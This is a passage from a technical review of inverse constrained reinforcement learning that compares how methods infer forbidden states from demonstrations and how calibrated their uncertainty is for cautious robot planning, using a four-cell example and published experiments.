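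The experiment by Shah and colleagues doesn't show that their method separates dislike from prohibition. The learned reward weights for water, the forbidden terrain, were negative for both types of expert, and the paper counts this as correct. Water was therefore both disliked and forbidden, and either would explain why nobody entered it. A better test would include a terrain that everyone dislikes but anyone may cross. Shah and colleagues do warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm treats a tile that the experts merely disliked as a wall.

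Modelling the two types separately also added little. Across 50 random datasets, a version that fitted a single preference to everyone found 93.5% of the forbidden states, and 85.7% of the states it marked were forbidden. The two-type version scored 95.5% and 87%, gains much smaller than the variation between datasets. The single-preference version had a mean squared error of 0.027, the same as the full method in a separate comparison, where the maximum-likelihood algorithm of McPherson and colleagues scored 0.25. If the two tests are comparable, most of the improvement over that algorithm comes from something other than modelling the types separately. The user also has to choose the number of types in advance, and choosing the wrong number can merge different preferences into one distorted reward.

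### Wrong or learned dynamics

An error in the dynamics model can add a route that doesn't exist or omit one that does. Suppose a flight of steps blocks route 1 for bicycles, and the observer's map doesn't show them. A worst-case observer concludes after one trip that $p$ or $q$ is forbidden, and a Bayesian observer is more than 99.9% sure of this after ten. Both cells may be open to a robot that can climb steps. Omitting route 1 from the model would be less harmful, because the observer would learn nothing about $p$ and $q$.

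Random disturbances seem to matter less than phantom routes. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to simulated robots' movements, the methods were generally robust until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, because it made the learned constraints stricter. Gaurav and colleagues found that a little randomness improved the constraints learned on a slippery grid, but too much hindered learning.

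Zhang and colleagues analyse how an error in learned dynamics shifts the result when the constraint's shape is known. Their program looks for the constraint parameters $\theta$ that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions, with a neural network standing in for the unknown dynamics. Let $\hat\psi$ be the network's weights, $\psi$ some nearby weights, and $z^*$ the program's full solution, which contains $\theta$ and the multipliers. If $F(z,\psi)=0$ collects the equations that the solution satisfies, then

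$$\|z^*(\psi)-z^*(\hat\psi)\|\ \le\ \bigl\|(\nabla_zF)^{-1}\nabla_\psi F\bigr\|\cdot\|\psi-\hat\psi\|+\mathcal O\bigl(\|\psi-\hat\psi\|^2\bigr).$$

The first factor on the right converts errors in the dynamics into errors in the constraint. It is large when the demonstrations only weakly determine $\theta$, because $\nabla_zF$ is then nearly singular.

The bound is hard to use as an error bar. It holds only in some neighbourhood of $\hat\psi$ whose size the theorem doesn't give, and it measures error in network weights, although networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. It also requires $\nabla_zF$ to be invertible, which rules out any constraint that could vary continuously without changing the fit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases like $p$ and $q$, where the data don't determine the constraint.

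In tests of this program, a single expert route was enough to fit the dynamics and recover one unknown number. The method found a quadcopter's obstacle exactly and put the limit on Half-Cheetah's position at −2.98 instead of −3. It made the radius of a simulated swimmer's obstacle 10% too large. It did worst on Ant, where it put the limit at −2.05 instead of −3 and so forbade a strip of allowed ground. Zhang and colleagues link this to the Ant demonstrations, which satisfied the optimality conditions less closely, so the error may come from the demonstrator rather than the dynamics. ICSDICE, given the same family of constraints, put the Ant limit at −3.99, which would let the robot into forbidden ground.

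For constraints of unknown shape, Counterfactual KKT trains a neural network on the optimality conditions along the expert's routes and on synthetic routes with higher reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that every synthetic route contains a violation if the expert is globally optimal and the learned dynamics and estimated future rewards are exact. These conditions don't hold exactly in practice, so they checked the selected routes against the true constraint. Every selected route contained a violation on three of the five robot tasks, and 92% and 95% did on the other two. The remaining routes broke no constraint, so they are false evidence against allowed behaviour.

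The network trained only on synthetic routes rejected every step in a separate dataset, although between 26% and 77% of the steps obeyed the constraint, depending on the task. The network trained only on the optimality conditions instead accepted too many steps on four of the five tasks. With both kinds of evidence, the share of accepted steps differed from the true share by 12 percentage points on average.

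In four simulated mazes, the combined method also located forbidden regions better than ICSDICE. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71 for the combined method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, the predicted region was the highest-scoring 15% of each map, so the comparison measures where a method places the forbidden region but not whether it forbids the right amount.

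### How each framing shows that something is wrong

The following table shows what three of the mistaken observers above would see with the original rewards and hard constraints. The maximum-likelihood column uses a threshold of 0.1.

| What is really happening | Record of ten trips | Worst-case result, assuming an exact optimiser | Maximum likelihood | Posterior under the noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
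| An exact optimiser may not enter $p$, but $s$ is free | route 2 every time | $p$ or $q$ is forbidden, $s$ is undetermined (correct) | $\{p,s\}$, perfect fit | $s$ forbidden: 0.947 |
| Route 1 is off limits, and the courier breaks the rule once | route 2 nine times, route 1 once | no consistent set | empty set, poor fit | $p$ and $q$ certainly allowed |
| Nothing is forbidden, but the courier likes route 2 | route 2 every time | $p$ or $q$ is forbidden (false) | $\{p,s\}$, perfect fit | $p$ or $q$ forbidden: above 0.999 |

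The observer can detect a wrong assumption only in the record with a violation. In the worst-case approach the program then has no solution, because the trips along route 2 require $p$ or $q$ to be forbidden and the trip along route 1 requires both to be allowed. This doesn't show which assumption to drop. Discarding the one odd trip leaves route 1 closed, whereas allowing the courier to incur up to twice the minimum cost leaves it open. Programs that minimise the violation of the KKT conditions, such as Zhang and colleagues', always return an answer, so the observer has to check how much violation remains.

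Maximum likelihood gives a warning that is easier to miss. When the greedy algorithm stops, the KL divergence between the predicted and observed routes is 1.03, while a correct model would leave about 0.1 on average with ten trips. The algorithm computes this divergence, but its stopping rule depends only on how much the next constraint would lower it, and a user who reads only the list of constraints won't see it.

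The posterior alone doesn't reveal that the assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong, just as it doesn't reveal that a library lacks the true constraint. The sampler in BICRL uses only ratios of likelihoods, so a low overall likelihood goes unnoticed. To detect the error, the observer has to draw constraint sets from the posterior, simulate ten trips under each, and compare the simulated records with the real one. When the posterior gives the empty set 31% and $\{s\}$ 69%, only about one simulated record in 40,000 contains nine or more trips along route 2, so the model is almost certainly wrong.

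The same check would miss the errors in the other two records, because the mistaken model correctly predicts route 2 every time. Detecting them takes a different task, such as one where roadworks close route 2 for a day. A courier who merely liked route 2 will then take route 1 nine times in ten. The exact optimiser who may not enter $p$ will take route 3, and the observer will learn that $s$ was permitted.

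## Calibrated caution: what each framing delivers

A robot that acts on inferred constraints has to decide how much to give up to avoid a cell that may be forbidden. To decide well, it needs calibrated uncertainty estimates and a sensible rule for choosing a route based on them.

### Calibration, coverage and caution

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies. If an observer gives 1,000 cells a 10% probability of being forbidden, about 100 of them should turn out to be forbidden. Coverage is the corresponding property for sets, and is how often the reported collection of constraint sets contains the true one. A 95% credible set should contain the true constraint set in about 95 places out of 100.

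Calibration and coverage are both easy to achieve in useless ways. If half of all cells are forbidden, an observer who ignores the demonstrations and gives every cell a 50% probability of being forbidden is perfectly calibrated. An observer who always reports all 16 constraint sets of the four-cell world has 100% coverage. So calibration is useful only if the probabilities also respond to evidence, and coverage is useful only if the reported collection is small.

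Caution is a property of an agent's behaviour, so two agents can differ in caution even when they agree that a cell has a 2% chance of being forbidden. One may cross it while the other takes a long detour because a violation would harm it more. The extra distance measures the second agent's caution. Caution matches the real risk when an agent detours wherever the expected harm of crossing outweighs the extra distance, and nowhere else.

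### When a posterior is calibrated

Bayes' rule guarantees calibration under two conditions. The true constraint set must come from the observer's prior, and demonstrators must behave as the likelihood assumes. To see why, imagine many towns that meet both conditions, and collect those where the observer ends up with probability $x$ that $q$ is forbidden. Among towns with the same demonstrations $\mathcal D$, the share where $q$ is forbidden is the posterior probability, which is $x$. Pooling these groups leaves the share at $x$:

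$$P\bigl(q\in C\;\big|\;P(q\in C\mid\mathcal D)=x\bigr)=x.$$

With priors of 0.5, the posterior probability that $q$ is forbidden is 0.667 in every town where a long record shows that route 1 is closed, and $q$ is forbidden in about 667 of every 1,000 such towns.

A Bayesian guarantee is about the average town. As *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) explains, it holds the dataset fixed and treats the truth as random, whereas a frequentist guarantee holds the truth fixed and treats the dataset as random. The difference matters for an observer whose prior for $q$ is 0.01 and whose 95% credible set, leaving $s$ aside, contains only $\{p\}$. If the prior is right, that set covers the truth in 98% of towns, but never in towns where only $q$ is forbidden.

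Worst-case bounds don't have this weakness. They hold in every town, as long as the demonstrator meets the assumptions and the true constraint belongs to the family the observer considers. If the demonstrator is noisy but the observer assumes an exact optimiser, coverage drops. After one trip along route 2, the six sets the observer judges consistent contain the truth with probability 0.916 under the uniform prior, so the guarantee fails in about one town in twelve.

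Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds do not measure how likely an undetermined cell is to be forbidden. Cell $q$ is undetermined whether cells like it are forbidden half the time or one time in a hundred. A point estimate such as $\{p\}$ gives the planner even less information, because it lists $q$ as allowed with no estimate of the risk.

### A shortcut through $q$

Suppose the robot gets a new task after the long record of trips along route 2. A shortcut through $q$ costs 1, and a route through $r$, which is known to be allowed, costs 3. The shortcut saves 2 but may break the rule.

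An expected-cost planner adds a price $V$ for a violation, weighted by its probability. It takes the shortcut if

$$1+P(q)\,V<3,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad V<\frac{2}{P(q)}.$$

A planner with a chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation, here to 5%, and takes the lowest-cost route within that limit. The table compares the planners under the two priors for $q$ from earlier. The posterior probability is 0.667 with a prior of 0.5, and with a prior of 0.01 it is 0.02 however many trips the observer sees.

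| Planner | If $P(q)=0.667$ | If $P(q)=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate $\{p\}$ | shortcut | shortcut |
| Worst case | route through $r$ | route through $r$ |
| Expected cost | route through $r$ if a violation costs more than 3 | route through $r$ if a violation costs more than 101 |
| 5% chance constraint | route through $r$ | shortcut |

Planning with the point estimate leads to the shortcut whether the penalty for a violation is 2 or 2 million, while the worst-case planner avoids it even if the penalty is 0.01. Only the expected-cost planner takes the size of the penalty into account, and someone has to give it both a probability and a penalty. If it guards against every possible prior for $q$, so that $P(q)$ could be 1, it avoids the shortcut whenever the penalty is more than 2.

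The chance constraint gives opposite answers under the two priors, although the demonstrations are the same. It also implies a penalty for violations that changes with the saving. With a saving of 2, a 5% limit is equivalent to a penalty of 40 per violation. With a saving of 0.1, the same limit is equivalent to a penalty of 2, so the robot would accept a 4% chance of breaking the rule to save almost nothing.

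Now suppose the route through $r$ no longer leads to the goal, and the only remaining routes go through $q$, at a cost of 1, and through $s$, at a cost of 3. The worst-case planner has no plan, because the inner bound contains only $r$. With priors of 0.5, the posterior after ten trips gives a probability of 0.63 that both $q$ and $s$ are forbidden, so the robot probably has no permitted way to the goal. If a violation costs 20, the expected-cost planner goes through $q$ only if failing to deliver would cost more than about 14.3.

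### Planning with a belief over constraints

Chou, Ozay and Berenson point out that the guaranteed safe region can be tiny or disconnected, which leaves a worst-case planner with no route. They designed their 2020 planner, which acts on a belief over the consistent set $\mathcal F$, for this situation.

Their likelihood is simple. If the demonstrations are locally optimal under the constraint parameters $\theta$, they count as equally probable, whatever $\theta$ is. Otherwise they are impossible. Updating then deletes the inconsistent values and rescales the prior over the rest:

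$$b(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal F}p(\theta')\,d\theta'}\quad\text{for }\theta\in\mathcal F,\qquad b(\theta)=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

Applying the same rule to an exact optimiser in the four-cell example gives each of the six consistent sets a probability of one-sixth. Cell $q$ is then forbidden with probability 0.667 and $s$ with probability 0.5, and these probabilities are the same after one trip as after a hundred. If the robot has to choose between the two cells, $s$ is now safer, whereas $q$ was safer under the noisy model.

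The equal-probability assumption can harm calibration even if the prior is right. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left. Under one candidate constraint, passing on either side would be locally optimal, and under another, only passing on the left would be. If the demonstrator picks at random among locally optimal routes, the demonstration is half as probable under the first candidate as under the second, but the assumption gives it the same probability under both.

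Finding all of $\mathcal F$ is the hard part because $\mathcal F$ is usually infinite. The algorithm finds the largest box of parameter values that all satisfy the KKT conditions, sets that box aside, and repeats until no such values remain. Chou and colleagues prove that the boxes cover all of $\mathcal F$ if the algorithm stops, and that it always stops when the forbidden region is a union of boxes.

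The planner then solves a chance-constrained problem by choosing some boxes inside $\mathcal F$ and a route that is safe under every parameter value in them. With a uniform prior, the route is safe with probability at least equal to the boxes' share of the volume of $\mathcal F$. A third theorem shows that any route found this way meets the chance constraint, though a lower-cost one may exist.

If nobody has set a limit on the risk, the planner can choose the safest route or minimise cost divided by the probability of safety. In the shortcut task with $P(q)=0.667$, the shortcut and the route through $r$ tie, with ratios of $1/(1/3)=3$ and $3/1=3$. With $P(q)=0.02$, the shortcut's ratio falls to 1.02, so the planner prefers it. The ratio has no term for the harm of a violation. It equals an expected cost in which the penalty for a violation is the route's cost divided by its probability of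 safety, or about 1.02 in the second case. That penalty is reasonable for a robot arm that can touch a shelf, back off and try again, but not for a vehicle beside a cliff.

The algorithm updates its belief and replans as the robot moves, and it can compute some of these contingency plans in advance. When a robot arm hits something, the collision may show only that some point on the arm is touching an obstacle. This is the same "at least one of these" condition that links $p$ and $q$, and the belief update handles it directly.

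### What the belief was worth in simulation

In one test, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. One demonstration left part of the obstacle's size and the limit on control effort undetermined, and no route could satisfy every consistent constraint within the time allowed. Chou and colleagues drew true constraints uniformly from the consistent set and counted violations before the quadrotor reached its goal. Their planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled constraints and tried to satisfy as many as it could averaged 1.30, and an optimistic one that avoided only the region guaranteed to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

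The planner calculated that the first plan had a 69.1% chance of meeting no violation, and that the four contingency plans had chances of 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98%. These figures imply 0.52 violations on average, close to the 0.54 in the test. The distribution of violations over 500,000 simulated trials matched the prediction closely.

Because the true constraints came from the planner's own belief, this calibration test shows that the planner computes its probabilities correctly, but not how often real obstacles have the sizes that a uniform prior implies. When Chou and colleagues kept the same demonstration but switched to a prior that favours larger obstacles, the planned routes became more cautious.

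A quadrotor in a simulated maze had 30 uncertain obstacle dimensions and could see two metres ahead. The belief-based planner reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28. A planner restricted to guaranteed safe routes had a cost of 6.29, about five times as high, and an optimistic explorer averaged 5.51. The belief-based planner could approach uncertain passages because it was required to see any possible obstacle in time to brake, so a wrong guess led to a detour rather than a crash.

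In a third test, a simulated robot arm had to move from below a shelf to above it and bumped into a box that its model did not include. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the bump, so the algorithm added a second one and replanned. The arm moved 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a planner without the demonstrations and 143.31 for an optimistic one. But the algorithm took about 30 minutes to process one uncertain contact, which is too slow for most robots to use while moving.

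### A constraint that is strict enough with a stated confidence

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose how sure to be. The user supplies a confidence level $\lambda$, and the method, CA-ICRL, aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$. If the unknown rule is a minimum gap between cars, a 90% constraint should be a gap at least as large as the true minimum nine times in ten. (The paper's impact statement has this the wrong way round, and asks for the true minimum to be at least as large as the learned gap.)

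In the four-cell example, we can compute exactly the smallest set of cells that contains all the truly forbidden ones with probability $\lambda$. With priors of 0.5 and ten trips, $\{p,s\}$ contains them all with probability one-third, and so does $\{q,s\}$. Any confidence level from 34% to 100% requires $\{p,q,s\}$, which leaves only the inner bound. With a prior of 0.01 for $q$, $\{p,s\}$ is enough at 98% confidence, and the shortcut is allowed. Raising the confidence level switches the result from a point estimate to the worst case, and the prior determines the level at which this happens.

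CA-ICRL has to work with continuous states, so it can't list sets. It lets $\phi(\tau)$ stand for the share of people who would judge route $\tau$ safe, and describes its uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution. Instead of the mean, it uses the value $\phi^*$ that the true share exceeds with probability $\lambda$:

$$P\bigl(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\bigr)=\lambda .$$

The two parameters of a Beta distribution, each minus 1, act as counts of evidence for and against the route. The table shows $\phi^*$ when all the evidence is favourable.

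| Evidence in favour | Mean | $\phi^*$ at 70% confidence | $\phi^*$ at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Higher confidence makes the constraint stricter, and more evidence loosens it. In CA-ICRL, however, the counts come from a neural network rather than from observations. The network compares the route with each expert route and assigns every comparison a fraction between 0 and 1 for and against. It is trained to make the expert's routes as likely as possible when $\phi^*$ replaces the constraint.

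This objective depends on the network only through $\phi^*$. With 150 expert routes, the counts can produce a $\phi^*$ anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.98 at any confidence level between 30% and 90%. A flexible enough network could therefore learn the same constraint whatever level the user asked for, so the objective doesn't ensure that a 90% constraint is strict enough 90% of the time. That property would have to come from the network's structure or the course of training, and only experiments can show whether it holds.

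### Violation rates are not coverage

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the five simulated robots and two highway tasks used earlier for VICRL, with 50 repetitions. With the confidence level at 70%, they report that the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, and they treat this as confirmation of the level. On the Walker robot, they tried levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and both violations and reward fell as the level rose, so in practice the setting controls how cautious the agent is.

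A violation rate below 30% doesn't confirm 70% confidence, though. If the learned constraint were strict enough in 70% of runs and the agent obeyed it, violations could occur only in the other 30%. But the rate can also be low when the constraint is never strict enough. If it were too loose in all 50 runs and the agent broke the true rule on 10% of its routes each time, the violation rate would be 10% and the coverage zero.

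The confidence level also applies to one route at a time. If the judgements on ten routes were independent and each had a 70% chance of being strict enough, all ten would be strict enough only 3% of the time.

Subramanian and colleagues measured calibration more directly in their appendix. For each robot, they simulated 500 routes, half of which obeyed the true constraint, sorted them into five bins by the network's score, and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. CA-ICRL had a lower calibration error than VICRL on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum. This is the only calibration comparison between two learned constraints among the methods described here.

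This test has some limits as a measure of caution. A score that is correct for an even mixture of allowed and forbidden routes is wrong for other mixtures. For example, a score of 0.8 should fall to 0.31 when forbidden routes are nine times as common as allowed ones. Each robot also had one fixed true constraint, so the test can't show how often the method is right across different constraints. Finally, a cautious quantile should not be calibrated in this sense, because it is meant to lie below the best estimate.

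CA-ICRL can also show when there are too few demonstrations. The user sets a target reward, and if the resulting policy falls short, collects more expert routes and trains again. With confidence set to 80%, reward on the Walker robot rose as the number of routes went from 100 to 200 to 300. In the four-cell example, if the user needed the shortcut through $q$, this procedure would never end, because the exact 80% constraint always includes $q$. The user would need a different task, but the procedure can't show that.

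Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that a policy will satisfy the true constraint. The method also assumes a known reward and infallible experts. It compares every new route with every expert route, so it slows down when there are many demonstrations.

### Protecting every route or only the chosen one

An inferred constraint that contains the entire true constraint protects the robot on any route it might take, but the robot needs protection only on the one it does take. Petrik and Russell make the same point about MDPs in which the transition probabilities, rather than the constraints, are unknown.

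In their setting, the planner has a set of plausible transition probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Researchers usually build the set as a confidence region that contains the true probabilities 95% of the time, so the worst case gives a lower bound on the return of every policy at once. These regions can be very large. In one of their examples, with three possible next states and ten observations, the standard formula for a 90% region admits any distribution within a distance of about 1.05, where the maximum possible distance is 2.

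For the policy the planner actually chooses, a weaker condition is enough. If that policy has value function $v$, the bound holds as long as the worst member $p$ of the set $\mathcal P$ predicts no more future value than the true probabilities $p^\star$ at each step:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\,p^{\top}v\ \le\ (p^{\star})^{\top}v .$$

The truth satisfies this if it belongs to $\mathcal P$, but it can also satisfy it from outside $\mathcal P$. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, alternates between planning and rebuilding the set around the value functions it has found so far, and stops when the set is adequate for the resulting policy.

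The same thing happens with constraints. Take the closed route from earlier with 30 doubtful cells, each with a prior probability of 0.001 of being forbidden. Almost all the posterior probability lies on the 30 sets that forbid a single cell, at 3.3% each, so a 95% credible set needs 29 of them. A planner that has to respect all 29 may enter only one of the 30 cells, an arbitrary one. But a route that crosses just one of the cells is safe with probability 96.6%, whichever cell it is. The planner can meet a 95% guarantee for that route by considering only the constraint sets that allow the cell. A route across two of the cells has a 6.8% risk, so it does not meet the guarantee.

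Choosing the route after seeing the data doesn't invalidate a Bayesian guarantee, because the posterior is conditional on the data. It would invalidate a frequentist guarantee for a single route, which is why confidence regions have to protect every policy at once. The Bayesian reduction in conservatism depends on the quality of the posterior, however. Petrik and Russell say that Bayesian regions can be much less conservative "given informative priors". The earlier *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) likewise concludes that Bayesian sets can give much tighter estimates of a policy's safe return. For constraint inference, that tightness comes partly from assumptions that can't be tested with the demonstrations.

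### Random outcomes and missing knowledge

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for caution. An action may have random results, which more data will not change (aleatoric uncertainty), and the observer may not know whether a state is forbidden (epistemic uncertainty). Their method, UAICRL, has a separate component for each.

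When outcomes are random, UAICRL replaces the limit on expected cost with a limit on a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes. Suppose a route has a 10% chance of a slip that costs 1. Its expected cost is 0.1. Half of the worst 20% of outcomes are slips, so the conditional value at risk at that level is 0.5. If the limit is 0.2, the route is acceptable by expected cost but not by conditional value at risk. To compute this risk measure, UAICRL learns the whole distribution of future costs instead of its mean.

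For missing knowledge, it compares several versions of the constraint network, made by randomly switching off parts of it. If $\Phi$ is the yes-or-no feasibility of a route $\tau$ and $\omega_m$ the weights of version $m$, the measure is

$$H\bigl[p(\Phi\mid\tau,\mathcal D)\bigr]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\bigl[p(\Phi\mid\tau;\omega_m)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution. If all ten versions give a route a probability of 0.5, both terms equal 1 bit and the measure is zero. If five versions give 1 and five give 0, the first term is still 1 bit, but the second is zero, so the measure is 1 bit. It therefore draws the same distinction as VICRL's Beta distributions.

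Xu and Liu then train the network to reduce this measure. They drop the first term, which they treat as independent of the weights, and reward each version for being uncertain about unfamiliar routes. The measure is zero if every version outputs 0.5, so the measured uncertainty can fall because all the versions become equally uncertain.

They also generate extra training routes. One generator imitates the expert's routes and another imitates the current policy's. They label each new route feasible or infeasible according to which generator produced it. This may help the network interpolate between similar routes, but the new routes contain no new evidence about the constraint, so treating them as independent demonstrations would count the same evidence more than once.

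Xu and Liu report that UAICRL violated constraints less often and earned more reward without violations than other methods in random environments. These results support the combined system, but they don't show whether its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong.

### Balancing reward against caution

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that scoring a whole route by multiplying the feasibility of its steps is too strict, since 50 steps at 0.98 each give a score of only 0.36. It can also be too lax, because a route with high enough reward remains attractive even if some of its steps score near 0.5.

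SafeQIL estimates how much each state resembles the demonstrated ones and penalizes unfamiliar states by the logarithm of that score. It also tries to cap the value of an action in an unfamiliar state at the value of the closest demonstrated state, so that a large reward can't draw the agent far from familiar states. (The printed formula selects the demonstrated state with the smallest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is presumably an error for the smallest distance.) The agent can still cross unfamiliar states if they lead back to familiar ones.

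Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks, and ran each method with three random seeds. The table shows reward followed by safety cost. Higher reward and lower cost are better.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
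| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL incurred less safety cost than the unconstrained agent on every task and gave up less reward than VICRL on the last two. But every learned agent violated the constraints. The human demonstrators never did, and they earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. The researchers tuned all the methods towards a trade-off between reward and safety cost, and chose most of the winners by the same trade-off. The results therefore show which method balances reward and safety cost well on these tasks under one particular weighting, but not whether an agent was cautious where the risk was high.

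Papadopoulos and Vouros write that SafeQIL "sidesteps the ambiguity and calibration issues inherent in constraint identification". It scores a state by its resemblance to the demonstrations, so an allowed cell that no demonstrator needed to visit can score as badly as a forbidden one.

Their measures are the usual ones in this field. In the comparison of 11 methods by Subramanian and colleagues, five learn a distribution over constraints, and only their own accepts a confidence level. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues compares 18 groups of algorithms by approach, type of states, dynamics, number of agents and the dataset's coverage, meaning how much of the environment the demonstrations reveal. It has no column for whether a method's uncertainty is accurate. Of the experiments described here, only the quadrotor test by Chou and colleagues and the calibration appendix for CA-ICRL check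 stated probabilities against frequencies. None of the experiments measures how often a reported collection of constraints contains the true one when the truths are drawn from outside the method's own belief.

### A simulation that would settle it

The missing test is not difficult to design.

1. Draw several thousand true constraint sets from a stated distribution, which need not be any method's prior.
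2. Simulate demonstrations under each one, with a stated model of the demonstrator.
3. Give the same demonstrations to every method, and record its cell probabilities, its reported collection of sets, and the route it chooses on a new task.
4. Compare stated probabilities with frequencies, for whole routes as well as for single cells.
5. Record how often each reported collection contains the truth, and how large it is.
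6. Repeat with other distributions of true constraints, other demonstrators and other prices for a violation.

The four-cell world shows why the last step matters. Suppose a violation costs 20, and consider only towns where a long record shows that route 1 is closed. In one region, $q$ is forbidden in 667 of 1,000 such towns, and in another, in 20 of 1,000. The table gives the average cost of the shortcut task.

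| Planner | Region with 667 | Region with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimate $\{p\}$ | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| Worst case | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost, prior of 0.5 for $q$ | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost, prior of 0.01 for $q$ | 14.3 | 1.4 |

The first and last planners behave identically, as do the middle two. In the region with 20, the planner with a well-calibrated 2% does no better than the one with no stated risk. An experiment that reports only reward and violations can't distinguish them. But when the penalty for a violation is 200, the planner with the 0.01 prior switches to the route through $r$, and its loss is 3 in both regions. The one that relies on $\{p\}$ still takes the shortcut, and its loss is 5.0 in the second region and 134 in the first.

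The test also needs enough draws. With 1,000 closed-route towns, a 2% rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so it is easy to tell from 5%. With only 50, an experimenter would see no violations 36% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and 8% of the time if it were 5%.

It should also report the results separately for each true constraint. Averaging over the second region hides the 20 towns where the planner with the 0.01 prior always breaks the rule. A frequentist guarantee would have to hold in those towns too, and when $V$ is 20 only the route through $r$ provides one.

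A simulation can't supply the real frequency of forbidden cells like $q$. That frequency has to come from places where someone already knows the rules. Scobee and Sastry's volunteers walked round an obstacle whose position the researchers knew. The same scoring would work in that experiment, with people in place of simulated demonstrators, if it used many different obstacles instead of one.
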